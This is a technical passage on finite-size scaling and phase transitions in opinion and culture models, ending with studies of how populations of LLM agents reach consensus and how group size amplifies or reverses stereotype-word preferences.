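The constants a and b are related. If A grows as t^e in an infinite population, then g(x) must grow as x^e for large x, and N drops out only if a = be. In the population with majority force β, the lasting majority grows as the square root of t = β − 1, so e = 1/2. Since b is also 1/2 there, a = 1/4. This is why the typical fluctuation at β = 1 shrinks only as N^(−1/4), as the previous section reported. The results of Pradhan's simulations collapsed onto one curve with the same values of a and b.

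The form also implies that rounding and shift both shrink as N^(−b). If the curve is steepest at a fixed value x₀ of t·N^b, then in a group of N agents it is steepest at t = x₀N^(−b), so this point approaches the true threshold as N grows. The width of the blurred region shrinks at the same rate.

### Finding the threshold

Collapse requires three unknowns at once: the threshold, a and b. The Binder cumulant, named after the physicist Kurt Binder, allows a researcher to find the threshold first. For an order parameter m that is zero on average when the group is disordered, it is

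U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote an average over many runs. If m follows a bell curve around zero, ⟨m⁴⟩ equals 3⟨m²⟩² and U is 0. If every run ends at either +m₀ or −m₀, ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. A larger disordered population is closer to 0, and a larger ordered one is closer to 2/3.

The factor N^(−a) appears to the fourth power in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it cancels, and U depends only on t·N^b. At the threshold, t is zero, so U has the same value at every size and the curves of U for different sizes should cross there. For agents who follow the average of the whole group with majority force β, the curves cross at β = 1, where U is about 0.27. In Pradhan's model with q = 2, the curves crossed at a value that matches the calculated 5/16.

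A typical analysis has five steps.

1. Run the system at several sizes, over the same range of settings around the suspected threshold.
2. Calculate U at each setting and find where the curves for pairs of sizes cross.
3. If the crossings move as the sizes grow, follow them to the value they approach.
4. Holding the threshold at that value, choose a and b so that the rescaled measurements scatter as little as possible around one curve.
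5. Make many artificial copies of the data by adding random noise of the measured size, or by resampling the runs, and repeat the analysis on each. The spread of the answers gives the errors.

*Unconventional Quantum Criticality in Long-Range Spin-1 Chains* (2026) largely follows this procedure for a chain of quantum particles. It locates the threshold from the points where the curves for chains of length L and 2L cross, then collapses the data from the five longest chains, which have 256 to 1,024 particles.

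The curves do not always cross. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, residents of two kinds move house when too few of their neighbours are like them. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) compared grids 40, 80 and 160 sites wide and found that the curves did not cross and the midpoint of the change kept moving in one direction. The paper concludes that the model has no phase transition of the usual kind, although a single grid size would have shown what looked like a threshold. If the curves stop varying with size and stay smooth, the change is a crossover, and a larger population will behave much like the largest one tested.

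### Galam's model of debate

The physicist Serge Galam proposed a model of how a minority opinion can win a public debate. Toral and Tessone use it to illustrate finite-size scaling, drawing on simulations they and their colleagues reported in *Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading*. In each round, N people split at random into new discussion groups of one to five, with equally many groups of each size on average. Everyone in a group adopts its majority opinion. If there is a tie, they all adopt the favoured opinion, which might be to keep things as they are.

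One group of each size has 15 places in total, so a person lands in a group of k with probability k/15. Let W_k be the chance that at least half of a random group of k hold the favoured opinion. If a share p of a very large population holds it now, the share after the next round is

F(p) = (W₁ + 2W₂ + 3W₃ + 4W₄ + 5W₅)/15.

At p = 0.36 the five chances are 0.36, 0.59, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Groups of three and five reduce the favoured opinion's share because it is in the minority, but ties in groups of two and four raise it by more. The share rises to 0.367, then to 0.377 and 0.393 over the next two rounds. In an infinite population the favoured opinion eventually wins completely.

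The share stays the same if F(p) = p, which happens at 0, at 1 and at the critical initial support, p_c = 0.3468. Near p_c, each round multiplies the share's distance from p_c by about 1.5, so a share that starts slightly above or below p_c moves further away from it.

In a finite population, chance affects who starts with which opinion and who meets whom. In these simulations each person starts with the favoured opinion with probability p, so the actual starting share typically misses p by about 0.48/√N. At N = 100 that is 0.048, much more than the 0.013 that separates 0.36 from the threshold, and later rounds amplify the error. What matters is the distance from the threshold compared with 1/√N, so the scaling variable is

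x = (p − 0.3468)√N.

Tessone and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Their results fell on one curve, and the chance that the favoured opinion wins was close to

½[1 + erf(x/1.17)].

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. This formula is the general form with a = 0 and b = 1/2. The table applies it to a start at p = 0.36. The 0.56 in the first row is an estimate, because that row's size is smaller than any that Tessone and colleagues simulated.

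| People | Chance that the favoured opinion wins from p = 0.36 | Starting support for which that chance is between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 24% to 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 31% to 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 33.6% to 35.7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 1 | 34.6% to 34.8% |

The debate's outcome is nearly a coin toss among 100 people but a certainty among a million. A researcher who ran only the small group could reasonably report that the debate has no clear tendency, and would be wrong about the large group. With the independent agents of the first section, a small group gave a noisy estimate of the right average. Here the average changes with N, so more runs with 100 people would not correct the error.

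Runs at different settings can have the same scaled distance from the threshold, x. For example, x is 1.32 for a population of 1,000 that starts at 38.9%, one of 10,000 that starts at 36.0% and one of a million that starts at 34.8%. The favoured opinion wins about 94% of the time in all three. A small population some way from the threshold can therefore show how often the favoured opinion would win in a large one close to it. The same function of x also fitted the simulations in which the largest discussion group had four members, although the threshold there is 0.2133.

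A proof for a closely related version of the model adds to the evidence from simulation that this is a real transition. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2019), in *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics*, proved that this version has a sharp threshold as N grows, provided all groups have between 3 and 16 members. If all groups have four members, the favoured opinion needs about 23% support to win. Their theorem does not cover the mix of one to five, so the evidence for its threshold is the formula for F and the simulations. If everyone meets in pairs, there is no threshold, so in a large population the favoured opinion wins from any fixed starting share above zero.

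### Range, rules, runs and a held-back size

The simulations of Galam's model covered a thousandfold range of N. A wide range helps distinguish between scaling laws that can agree closely over a narrow one. It also makes it more likely that the largest populations are wider than any correlation length the rules produce away from the threshold.

Premise 1 requires the agents to follow the same rule at every group size. If the majority force falls as the group grows, agents with the same prompt might have β = 1.2 in a group of 50 and β = 0.9 in a group of 1,000, on opposite sides of the threshold. A researcher who compared the two groups as if only N had changed would misread the result. One remedy is to measure β at each size and compare groups with the same β, even if that requires different prompts.

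Many runs are necessary because each run of a debate yields a single win or loss. It takes about 250 runs to distinguish a winning chance of 0.56 from an even chance at two standard errors. Estimating the Binder cumulant takes even more runs, because it contains the fourth power of m and a few unusual runs can dominate it.

The best check is to leave the largest size out of the fit, write down a prediction for it and only then run it. A small error in the estimated threshold can make the prediction badly wrong. In Galam's model, the favoured opinion is practically certain to win among a million people if 35% hold it at the start, but a researcher who had put the threshold at 35.18% instead of 34.68% would give it a 1.5% chance. Estimating the threshold from about forty runs with 1,000 people near it would typically produce an error of about that size. A prediction this close to the threshold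 is therefore a severe test, whereas the same error would make no difference if 45% held the opinion at the start.

A successful test supports the scaling law up to the held-back size. It is weaker evidence beyond that, because the test cannot detect a mechanism that has an effect only at larger sizes. For example, Wu and Xiao found that cooperation collapsed between 20 and 40 agents. A fit to groups of 5, 10 and 15 would not have predicted this if cooperation was steady in all three.

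The closest thing to a held-back test for LLM agents is in Itkin's *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026). He fitted surrogates to the opinions of 16 agents, tuned them on groups of 32 and tested them on new runs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. Each agent had four neighbours and the questions were the same at every size. The surrogates' error in predicting the average opinion followed no general trend with N, and the data did not establish a scaling exponent. The test was not very sensitive. Runs lasted three rounds, and each combination of question, size and input type had only one or two test runs. For 9 of the 23 model-question pairs that he could fit, every agent gave the same answer throughout the fitting data, so a surrogate could learn nothing about interaction from it.

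### Corrections to scaling

The scaling form is exact only in the limit of large systems close to the threshold. Smaller systems deviate from it, and physicists call these deviations corrections to scaling. Beach, Wang and Sandvik (2005), in *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections*, include them by letting the common curve stretch and slide a little at each size:

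A·L^a = (1 + cL^(−ω)) g(t·L^(1/ν) − dL^(−θ)).

The constants c and d set how large the corrections are, and ω and θ set how quickly they fade. Because of these corrections, Binder curves for small systems do not all cross at one point. *Phase boundary near a magnetic percolation transition* (2020) describes this effect in a magnet with missing atoms, where the crossings shift with size and approach the true threshold only as L grows. Step 3 above is needed because of this shift.

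Ignoring the corrections can produce a precise-looking but wrong answer. Beach and colleagues simulated cubic magnets from 4 to 14 atoms wide (64 to 2,744 atoms). Fitting the simple scaling form gave a critical temperature of 4.500 ± 0.002. With corrections, the same data gave 4.5114 ± 0.0002, in agreement with earlier simulations of much larger magnets. The first answer is off by almost six times its stated error, which covers only random noise and not the error from using the simple form. Beach and colleagues warn that data can sometimes be "shoehorned into collapse" with incorrect parameters, so a good-looking collapse is not sufficient evidence that the parameters are correct.

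Their result is also encouraging for anyone who cannot run large systems, because a magnet 14 atoms wide was enough with the corrected formula. They suggest that many accurate measurements at intermediate sizes may be more useful than a few at the largest possible size. For their magnet, size 16 alone takes as much computing time as all sizes from 4 to 12 together. But the corrected formula has more constants to fit, so it needs very precise data. It also assumes that small and large systems belong to the same universality class, which may not be true below some minimum size.

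Experiments with LLM agents provide much weaker evidence about large systems. De Nobili and colleagues measured how long groups of 50, 70, 90, 110 and 150 agents took to agree on a word. In the classical naming game with simple rule-following agents, this time grows as N^1.5. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the fitted exponent rose from about 1.3 to about 2.0 as the researchers made the model's answers more random. The higher value might mean that LLM agents follow a different law from the classical game, or it might reflect a correction that fades in larger groups, where the exponent would return to 1.5. A threefold range of N is too narrow to distinguish these explanations, so De Nobili and colleagues call their exponents "effective".

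The choice greatly affects a forecast. If two curves agree at 150 agents, but one grows as N^1.5 and the other as N^2, they differ by a factor of about 80 at a million agents. De Nobili and colleagues estimate that settling the question would take groups at least ten times as large as theirs, which they did not have the resources to run.

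## Real transitions and apparent ones

Suppose 100 agents switch abruptly from disagreement to agreement when a researcher raises a setting such as how closely each agent follows its neighbours. Several kinds of behaviour can look like this at a single group size. In a phase transition, the change becomes sharper as the group grows, and the point at which it happens settles at a definite value of the setting. In an apparent transition, the change looks abrupt at every size, but the value at which it happens drifts towards zero or infinity as the group grows. A crossover stays gradual even in an infinite population. Some effects are also strongest in groups of intermediate size, so a pattern that grows between 10 and 100 agents may have vanished at 1,000.

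Galam's debate model has a phase transition if people mix at random, because the critical support stays at 34.68% as the population grows and only the blurred region around it shrinks. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* reports a crossover instead for Schelling's model with the usual eight neighbours. On grids from 20 to 320 sites wide, residents began to segregate when they required about 27% of their neighbours to be like them, with no drift as the grid grew. The variance of the segregation index was inversely proportional to the number of sites, as it is for an average of independent quantities. Near the crossover, one resident's departure sets off a chain of only about 1.6 moves on average, so distant parts of the grid segregate almost independently.

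### Transitions that drift away

Toral and Tessone take their first example of an apparent transition from physics. The one-dimensional sine-Gordon model describes a surface as a row of N heights. Neighbouring heights attract each other, each height is pulled towards certain evenly spaced levels, and heat disturbs both tendencies. Ares, Cuesta and colleagues studied this model in *Apparent phase transitions in finite one-dimensional sine-Gordon lattices*. Two members of the team had already proved that it has no phase transition, and that an infinite row is rough at every temperature above zero. But when the team simulated rows of up to 2,000 sites with two different methods, the surface looked flat below a temperature of about 0.8, in the model's units, and rough above it.

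The explanation lies in the steps between one level and the next, which make the surface rough. The chance of a step at any one site falls roughly as e^(−E/T), where E is the energy of a step and T is the temperature. If this chance is well below 1/N, the whole row probably contains no step and looks flat. Setting the two equal gives the apparent transition temperature,

T* ≈ E/ln N.

Halving T* therefore requires squaring the number of sites. Ares and colleagues calculated that lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10^30 sites. They warn that finite-size analysis becomes questionable when the transition is still far from its limiting value at every size anyone can simulate. The two-dimensional version of the model, which has a real transition, gives very similar simulation results.

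The ring of agents discussed earlier has an apparent transition of the same kind. With majority force β, neighbours disagree at about one link in 1 + e^β, so the ring looks united only if β is above roughly ln N. This threshold is about 3 for 20 agents and 14 for a million.

Galam's model also behaves differently if people stay where they are. In the neighbourhood version, N people occupy fixed sites on a square grid. At each step, a program picks one person and draws a rectangle around them, with sides of one to five sites. Everyone inside debates by the same rule as before. The critical support, now defined as the starting share at which the favoured opinion wins half the time, falls towards zero as N grows.

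Tessone and colleagues found that a compact patch of supporters tends to shrink if it is below a certain size and to spread over the whole grid if it is larger. A larger population is more likely to contain a patch above that size by chance, and one is enough for the opinion to spread. Under identical rules, a favoured opinion that starts with 20% support can therefore lose most of the time in a small population and win most of the time in a large one.

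It is less clear how fast the critical support falls. Toral and Tessone give it as N^−0.48, which would make it 83 times smaller at a million people than at 100. The original simulations by Tessone and colleagues, with the same maximum rectangle and range of sizes, gave N^−0.24, only a ninefold fall. The two studies updated the grid differently, but Tessone and colleagues found that this hardly affects the exponent. Since N is the square of the grid's width, N^−0.24 equals the width to the power −0.48, so Toral and Tessone probably reported the exponent for the width as the exponent for N.

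Neither exponent can hold indefinitely as the population grows. Even a lone supporter has a small chance of starting a patch that takes over, so in extremely large populations the critical support must fall as 1/N.

### Culture with random drift

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled why cultural differences persist even though people grow more alike when they interact. Each agent on a grid has F cultural features, such as language or dress, and each feature takes one of q possible traits. Two neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree. When they interact, one copies a trait from the other. Neighbours with no traits in common never interact, so the population can freeze into separate cultures.

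Without any randomness beyond this, the model has a real transition from one dominant culture at small q to many small ones at large q. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, located such a transition precisely by making the traits numbers between 0 and 1 and treating two traits as the same if they lie within a distance d. They measured how much the number of cultural domains varied between runs, and the curves for different grid sizes crossed at nearly the same point, d = 0.0784. Near this value, the density of domains on grids of 10,000 to 640,000 agents also collapsed onto one curve.

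Axelrod suspected that random changes of trait, which he called cultural drift, would be the most interesting extension of his model. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues added drift in *Global culture*. At each step, with probability r (the drift rate), a random agent changed one feature to a random trait. The model had 10 features and up to 100 traits, enough that without drift the population froze into many cultures. A very small drift rate produced a single culture instead, because a random change could give two frozen neighbours something in common and restart their interaction. A higher drift rate brought diversity back.

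The rate at which diversity returns depends on how long the population takes to absorb one change. Klemm and colleagues estimated this with a mean-field argument. Suppose that x agents carry a new trait and N − x do not. A random pair contains one of each with probability close to 2x(N − x)/N², and copying is then equally likely to raise or lower x by one. Starting from one carrier, the average number of steps until the trait has either disappeared or spread to everyone is

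N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) ≈ N ln N.

The critical drift rate for a population of N agents is about 1/(N ln N). If random changes are rarer than this, the population usually becomes uniform again before the next one, but more frequent changes accumulate. Klemm and colleagues simulated 100 to 10,000 agents on a square grid and plotted the size of the largest culture against rN ln N, where r is the drift rate. The results for different population sizes fell onto one curve.

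At a drift rate of one in 10,000, the changeover happens at roughly 1,400 agents. A group of 100 would mostly share one culture, and a group of 100,000 would remain diverse. Toral and Tessone report that the critical rate falls even faster, as 1/N², if the agents are arranged in a line. They also found that the transition in q shifts with N in a network with a few highly connected hubs, even without random changes. It doesn't shift in a small-world network, which is a grid with some long-distance links.

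Small grids can also suggest the wrong trend. When Campos and colleagues added copying errors to their model, the largest culture's share rose towards 100% as the grid grew from 625 to 10,000 agents. But they had to discard runs that did not settle within a time limit, and such runs became more common on larger grids. They conclude that a large society with continuing errors is unlikely to converge on one culture. This is plausible, but they infer it from runs settling less often as grids grew and from how traits spread in smaller grids, not from completed runs on very large ones.

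### Groups of the right size

Some effects of size have no threshold. Tessone and Toral, in *System size stochastic resonance in a model for opinion formation*, simulated a small-world network of people who each hold one of two opinions. At each update, one person adopts the majority opinion of their contacts. With a probability of at most 3%, the person then follows a fashion that switches from one opinion to the other every 64 rounds. Finally, with a probability of 31%, the person picks an opinion at random.

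Without the fashion, the group's majority reverses at random times, and the average wait between reversals grows exponentially with N. A group of 10 reverses so often that the fashion makes little difference, while a group of 1,000 reverses so rarely that its majority stays the same through most changes of fashion. A group of 100 reverses roughly in time with the fashion. Physicists call this effect system-size stochastic resonance.

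The response is strongest when the average wait is about half the fashion's full period, P. If the wait is τe^(cN), where τ and c are constants for a given level of randomness, the best size is

N* ≈ (1/c) ln(P/2τ).

So when a fashion changes much more slowly, the group size that follows it best is only somewhat larger. Pikovsky, Zaikin and de la Casa, in *System size resonance in coupled noisy systems and in the Ising model*, found the same effect in coupled oscillators, where a group of 35 followed a weak signal better than groups of 15 or 80. With a strong signal, the response rose with N instead of peaking.

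Groups of 100 people would follow fashion better than groups of 10, but groups of 1,000 would follow it less well, so an experiment with only the two smaller sizes would wrongly suggest that larger groups always do better. To learn whether a weak, regularly changing recommendation could steer its agents, a company would need to test group sizes on both sides of any peak and change the recommendation as often as it planned to in use.

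### Whether to take the infinite limit

Toral and Tessone argue from these cases that the infinite-population limit is unsuitable for societies. A piece of ordinary matter has around 10^23 particles, but a social group usually has hundreds or thousands of members and at most a few million. In Galam's neighbourhood model, the critical support is zero in this limit, and so there is no transition. Toral and Tessone call this misleading, because any actual population has a definite critical support. For a given initial support, the usual winner also changes at a definite population size.

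Defenders of the infinite limit, in which the number of parts N goes to infinity, use it without claiming that infinite systems exist. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that the limit lets us deduce new, sharply defined behaviour from a theory of the parts. A weaker form of that behaviour already occurs at finite N, and he considers only this weaker form physically real. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, propose judging a finite system by whether systems of increasing size converge towards the infinite one. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) notes that some physicists have defined phase transitions without using the limit.

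The limit can also show that an explanation depends on unrealistic precision. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) treats the effect of drift on Axelrod's model as a sign of fragility, and raises the question of what simplest change to the model would preserve a transition despite noise. That is a reasonable response if the aim is to explain patterns in large societies, where some random change is unavoidable.

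Both sides accept that real populations are finite, and they disagree mainly about when the infinite-population limit is a good approximation. For an apparent transition, that depends on how quickly it drifts as the population grows.

| Model | Critical quantity | Falls as | Reduction from N = 100 to N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-Gordon, in a row | Temperature | 1/ln N | 3-fold |
| Galam, fixed neighbourhoods | Initial support | N^−0.24 or N^−0.48 | 9-fold or 83-fold |
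| Axelrod with drift, square grid | Drift rate | 1/(N ln N) | 30,000-fold |
| Axelrod with drift, line | Drift rate | 1/N² | 100,000,000-fold |

Among a million agents on Axelrod's square grid, the critical drift rate is about one in 14 million. Almost any realistic amount of drift exceeds that, so the infinite-size limit gives the right answer. In the sine-Gordon model, that limit gives the wrong answer at low temperatures for any row of buildable length. A forecast for a particular population therefore requires knowing how the transition point shifts with size, as well as the limit.

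### Language-model agents on a grid

Cristiano De Nobili looked for phase transitions among LLM agents in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, published in May 2026. He put copies of one model on a square grid whose opposite edges joined, so every agent had four neighbours. Each agent's state was "yes" or "no". At each step, a program picked a random agent, told it its neighbours' states and asked which state it would like. The grids held between 100 and 1,225 agents, and the study used about a billion model calls.

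De Nobili varied the sampling temperature, T, which controls how random a model's answers are. All three models showed more agreement at low temperatures than at high ones. He compared them with the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with its nearest neighbours. The Ising model has a real phase transition on a square grid.

The comparison uses the susceptibility,

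χ = (N/T)(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²),

where m runs from −1 if everyone answers "no" to 1 if everyone answers "yes". The bracket is the variance of the size of the majority. At a phase transition, the peak of χ grows as L^(γ/ν), where L is the width of the grid. The exponent γ/ν is 1.75 for the Ising model on a square grid. It is 0 for independent agents, because their variance shrinks as 1/N and cancels the factor N. It cannot stay above 2, because the variance itself cannot grow without limit.

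An LLM may prefer the word "yes" whatever its neighbours do. De Nobili therefore swapped the two labels in half of the runs, so that a preference for one word would favour opposite states in the two halves. The swap cancels the preference in some averages but does not remove it from any single run.

To separate influence from bias, he used the record of every choice. Let k be the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, which ranges from −4 to 4. He fitted

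ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = 2(h + Jk),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two answers. The slope gives J, the influence of each neighbour, and the value at k = 0 gives h, the bias. If agents agree because they follow one another, J is large. If they agree because each prefers the same answer anyway, h is large and the answers hardly change with k.

| Model | Fitted γ/ν | Influence J | Bias h |
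|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 0.35 at the lowest temperature | about 2.8 at the lowest temperature |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.75 ± 0.13 | near 0 throughout | falls steeply from 2.7 to near 0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1 to 0.2, with large uncertainty | falls slowly from 1.3 |

With Llama's values at the lowest temperature, an agent surrounded by four "no" neighbours still answers "yes" 94% of the time. In the Ising model at its threshold, where J = 0.44 and h = 0, an agent in the same position would answer "yes" 3% of the time. Llama was the only model whose influence came close to the Ising threshold, and its bias was still eight times as large as its influence.

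De Nobili concludes that all three language models show crossovers. The Ising model has a phase transition only without bias, and any steady bias replaces it with a smooth change. Raising the sampling temperature weakened influence and bias together, at different rates in each language model, so the agents did not follow the unbiased path where the Ising transition occurs. The three exponents also differ, which is evidence against a common universality class. He considers Phi-4-mini's match with 1.75 a coincidence because agents that barely respond to their neighbours cannot build up correlations across a large grid.

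Agents that share a bias can agree without interacting, so if h and J stay the same, a million of them will agree about as much as 400 do. Their unanimity would still come mostly from the preference of the one model they share.

### What such small grids can show

The evidence for strong bias is better than the explanation of the exponents. De Nobili attributes Phi-4-mini's exponent to the steep fall in its bias as the temperature rises. But for independent agents, N times the variance of m cannot exceed 1, however steeply the bias falls, so the peak should not grow with the size of the grid. Something else must have made it grow, such as a weak influence that the fit missed or differences between runs.

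Differences between runs can account for most of Mistral's result. At its peak, on a grid of 400 agents, |m| was about 1 with the original labels and about 0.5 with the labels swapped. Pooling the two halves equally gives

⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩² = 0.625 − 0.5625 = 0.0625,

even if m does not fluctuate at all within a run. This difference does not shrink as the grid grows, so χ rises in proportion to N and the exponent comes out as 2. If the same values of |m| held for 1,225 agents, pooling alone would give a χ of about 64 at T = 1.2, and De Nobili measured about 80. He instead attributes the exponent to small independent fluctuations, which would give 0.

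Phi-4-mini's two halves looked nearly symmetrical, so pooling may explain less of its exponent. But over a narrow range of sizes, a constant plus a small term proportional to N can resemble a power law with any exponent between 0 and 2. Calculating χ separately for each set of labels would show how much growth remains.

The fits for Llama and Phi-4-mini used a narrow range of grids, 10 to 24 sites wide. Over that range the peak grows 4.6-fold if the exponent is 1.75 and 5.8-fold if it is 2, and some settings had as few as six runs. Grids with an odd number of sites per side gave different exponents, so De Nobili left them out of the fits. *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) measured an exponent of 1.7526 ± 0.0007 in a physical model with a real Ising-type transition, using grids 32 to 128 sites wide. The smallest of those grids has about as many sites as De Nobili's largest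 grid has agents.

Schelling's model shows how a narrow range of sizes can mislead. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* measured how the variance of segregation changes with grid width in a version with 80 neighbours. Grids 40 and 80 sites wide gave an exponent of +0.81, which looked like fluctuations growing with size. Adding grids 160 and 320 sites wide changed the exponent to −2.70, a faster fall than ordinary averaging produces. The first result was misleading because the tolerance at which a grid segregates depends on its size. At the tolerance chosen for the comparison, the 40-site grid was still mixed and the 80-site grid had already segregated. De Nobili avoided this particular error by finding the peak separately at each size.

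A small grid works much better for measuring how one agent responds. Each agent sees four neighbours whatever the size of the grid, and the prompt does not mention N, so there is little reason to expect h and J to change as the grid grows. They do depend on the prompt's wording, and in preliminary tests other prompts dramatically changed the balance between them.

The main difficulty is that strongly biased agents rarely produce the neighbourhoods that would reveal their influence on one another. When nearly all agents answer "yes", few see four "no" neighbours, and De Nobili had to combine data from adjacent temperatures to fit Mistral's response at all. A researcher could avoid this by writing each possible set of neighbours into the prompt, without using a grid.

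## Naming games in which larger groups become predictable

De Nobili's largest grid held only about 12 times as many agents as his smallest. The naming game of Flint and colleagues covers a far wider range, from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's statement. It is the most direct test yet of premise 2 on LLM agents, because the model and the game stay the same and only N changes.

### The same agents at every size

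In the game described at the start, randomly paired agents are rewarded for choosing the same word out of two, and each remembers its last five encounters. The eleven word pairs come from a benchmark of social stereotypes and include {her, his}, {old, young} and {Black, White}. Flint and colleagues tested each pair with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. All agents in a population were copies of one model, so there were 44 combinations of model and word pair. The researchers usually ran each combination 1,000 times at each population size.

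Each agent reads a prompt describing a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and must say which word Player 1 should choose. The prompt does not depend on N, so the agents cannot react to the size of the group. Premise 1 therefore holds by design, and any change with N must come from the interactions. The large runs used stored decision probabilities, which closely matched direct play in the three cases where Flint and colleagues compared the two.

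### Preferences that groups amplify, create or reverse

An agent's preference is how often it picks each word when its memory is empty. The group's preference is the share of runs that end on each word. In groups of 24, the two preferences differed in three ways, all of which appeared with both GPT-4o and Llama.

With {American, Mexican}, single agents leaned towards "Mexican", and groups settled on it more often than single agents chose it. With {White, African}, single agents had no preference, but groups settled on "African" more often than on "White". With {straight, gay}, single agents preferred "straight", but groups mostly settled on "gay".

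A group can reverse its members' preference because that preference governs only each agent's first choice. Every later choice depends on the encounters the agent remembers, and a model that picks "straight" with an empty memory may lean towards "gay" once its memory contains both words. Flint and colleagues compared their results with a simpler naming game in which each agent has a fixed preference. In that game, a group can amplify a preference but cannot create or reverse one.

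The outcome also depended heavily on the model. For the word pair {her, his}, single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference, yet QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". Llama groups of 24 ended on the same word in almost every run, whereas GPT-4o groups of 24 showed only mild preferences.

### From near chance to near certainty

Flint and colleagues call the word that larger groups increasingly favour the "strong" word and the other the "weak" word. For GPT-4o and the word pair {White, African}, the strong word is "African", and its chance of winning rises steadily with group size.

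| Agents | Chance that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

The same trend appeared for all four models and all eleven pairs. Above a threshold size, which Flint and colleagues call N_c, every run that reached consensus ended on the strong word. The threshold was 2 for Llama with {short, tall} and about 10,000 for QwQ with {Black, White}. Group size could also change the kind of effect, as with Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay", which appeared only in groups of six or more.

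The threshold size N_c is approximate because it depends on the number of runs. If the weak word still won 0.3% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance that it never won in 1,000 runs. N_c is therefore the size at which the other outcome becomes too rare to observe, and an experiment with more runs would probably give a somewhat higher value.

### Early chance and later stability

Each agent makes its first choice with an empty memory, so the first choices are independent. If the agents are neutral, the chance that all N first choices agree is 2^(1 − N). That is 1 in 4 for three agents, 1 in 512 for ten and about 1 in 8 million for 24. Even without unanimity, if either word gains a small early lead in a small group, it soon fills most memories, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds (a round is N encounters).

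In a large group, the first choices split almost exactly according to the individual preference. The agents then have many encounters with both words in memory, and the model's response to mixed memories pushes nearly every run in the same direction. Flint and colleagues saw this shift toward predictability in how long runs took. At intermediate sizes, most runs ended quickly but some took much longer. As N increased, runs that ended on the weak word began to take longer than those that ended on the strong word, and eventually no runs ended on the weak word.

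To explain the large-group outcomes, they used the mean-field equations for the share of agents with each possible memory and checked whether each consensus would survive a small disturbance. Suppose everyone agrees on "straight", except that a few memories contain a stray "gay". An agent with such a memory may say "gay" in its next encounter and so put the word into its partner's memory too. If each stray word leads to fewer than one further stray word on average, the disturbance dies out and the consensus is stable. If it leads to more than one, the disturbance grows.

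A small disturbance to a consensus changes as e^(λt), where t is the number of encounters per agent, so the consensus is stable if λ is negative. The preprint by Flint and colleagues lists λ for both words in each pair, including these four cases.

| Model and pair | λ, first word | λ, second word | Outcome in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, {White, African} | −0.616 | −0.918 | "African" |
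| Llama, {straight, gay} | 0.255 | −0.060 | "gay" |
| Llama, {less, more} | 0.207 | 0.169 | no consensus |
| Llama, {old, young} | about 0 | 0.048 | no consensus |

When Llama agents choose between "straight" and "gay", only agreement on "gay" is stable. In a large group that agrees on "straight", a few stray uses of "gay" would grow by about 29% per encounter.

For GPT-4o and the word pair {White, African}, consensus on either word is stable, so the outcome depends on the basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to each consensus. A large group that starts with empty memories is in the basin of "African". In a small group, a few chance choices can move the group into the basin of "White".

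Galam's debate model worked in a similar way, because what mattered there was the distance from a boundary compared with fluctuations of about 1/√N. If the same holds for this naming game, the chance that the strong word wins should be about

½[1 + erf(c√(N/2))],

where c is a constant that depends on the model and the word pair. Setting c so that the formula gives 0.720 for ten agents yields 0.63 for three, 0.967 for 100 and practically 1 for 1,000. Those values are close to the measured ones, although four measurements cannot establish the law.

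Both words are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair in the preprint's table. These include all eleven pairs for GPT-4o and for Phi-4, but only two of the eleven for Llama. This may be why Llama groups were already so predictable at N = 24, since a group rarely reaches a consensus by chance if every small disturbance pushes it away from that consensus.

Large Llama groups never reached consensus on {less, more} or {old, young}, although small ones did. For {less, more}, both consensus states are unstable, so the group stays in a mixture. For {old, young}, one is unstable and the other is on the borderline. Flint and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,000 rounds, so these groups may just have been slow. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) allowed 100,000 rounds, and still no group of 1,000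 or more agents reached consensus on either pair when any two agents could interact. With QwQ and {husband, wife}, large groups always reached consensus, but a few small groups failed to.

### What a test with 24 agents would have shown

Suppose a researcher had run GPT-4o on {White, African} with only 24 agents. The formula above gives "African" a chance of about 0.82 to 0.85, depending on whether c comes from the result for 10 agents or for 100. The researcher would report that roughly one group in six settles on "White" and might wrongly expect the same of a group of a million agents, which would practically never settle on "White".

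The error could be larger for QwQ with the word pair {Black, White}, where the threshold is about 10,000 agents. If the same formula applies, the strong word wins only about 56% of runs with 24 agents. A researcher with 100 runs could not distinguish that from an even split and would probably conclude that the group has no preference, even though the other word never wins in a group of 10,000.

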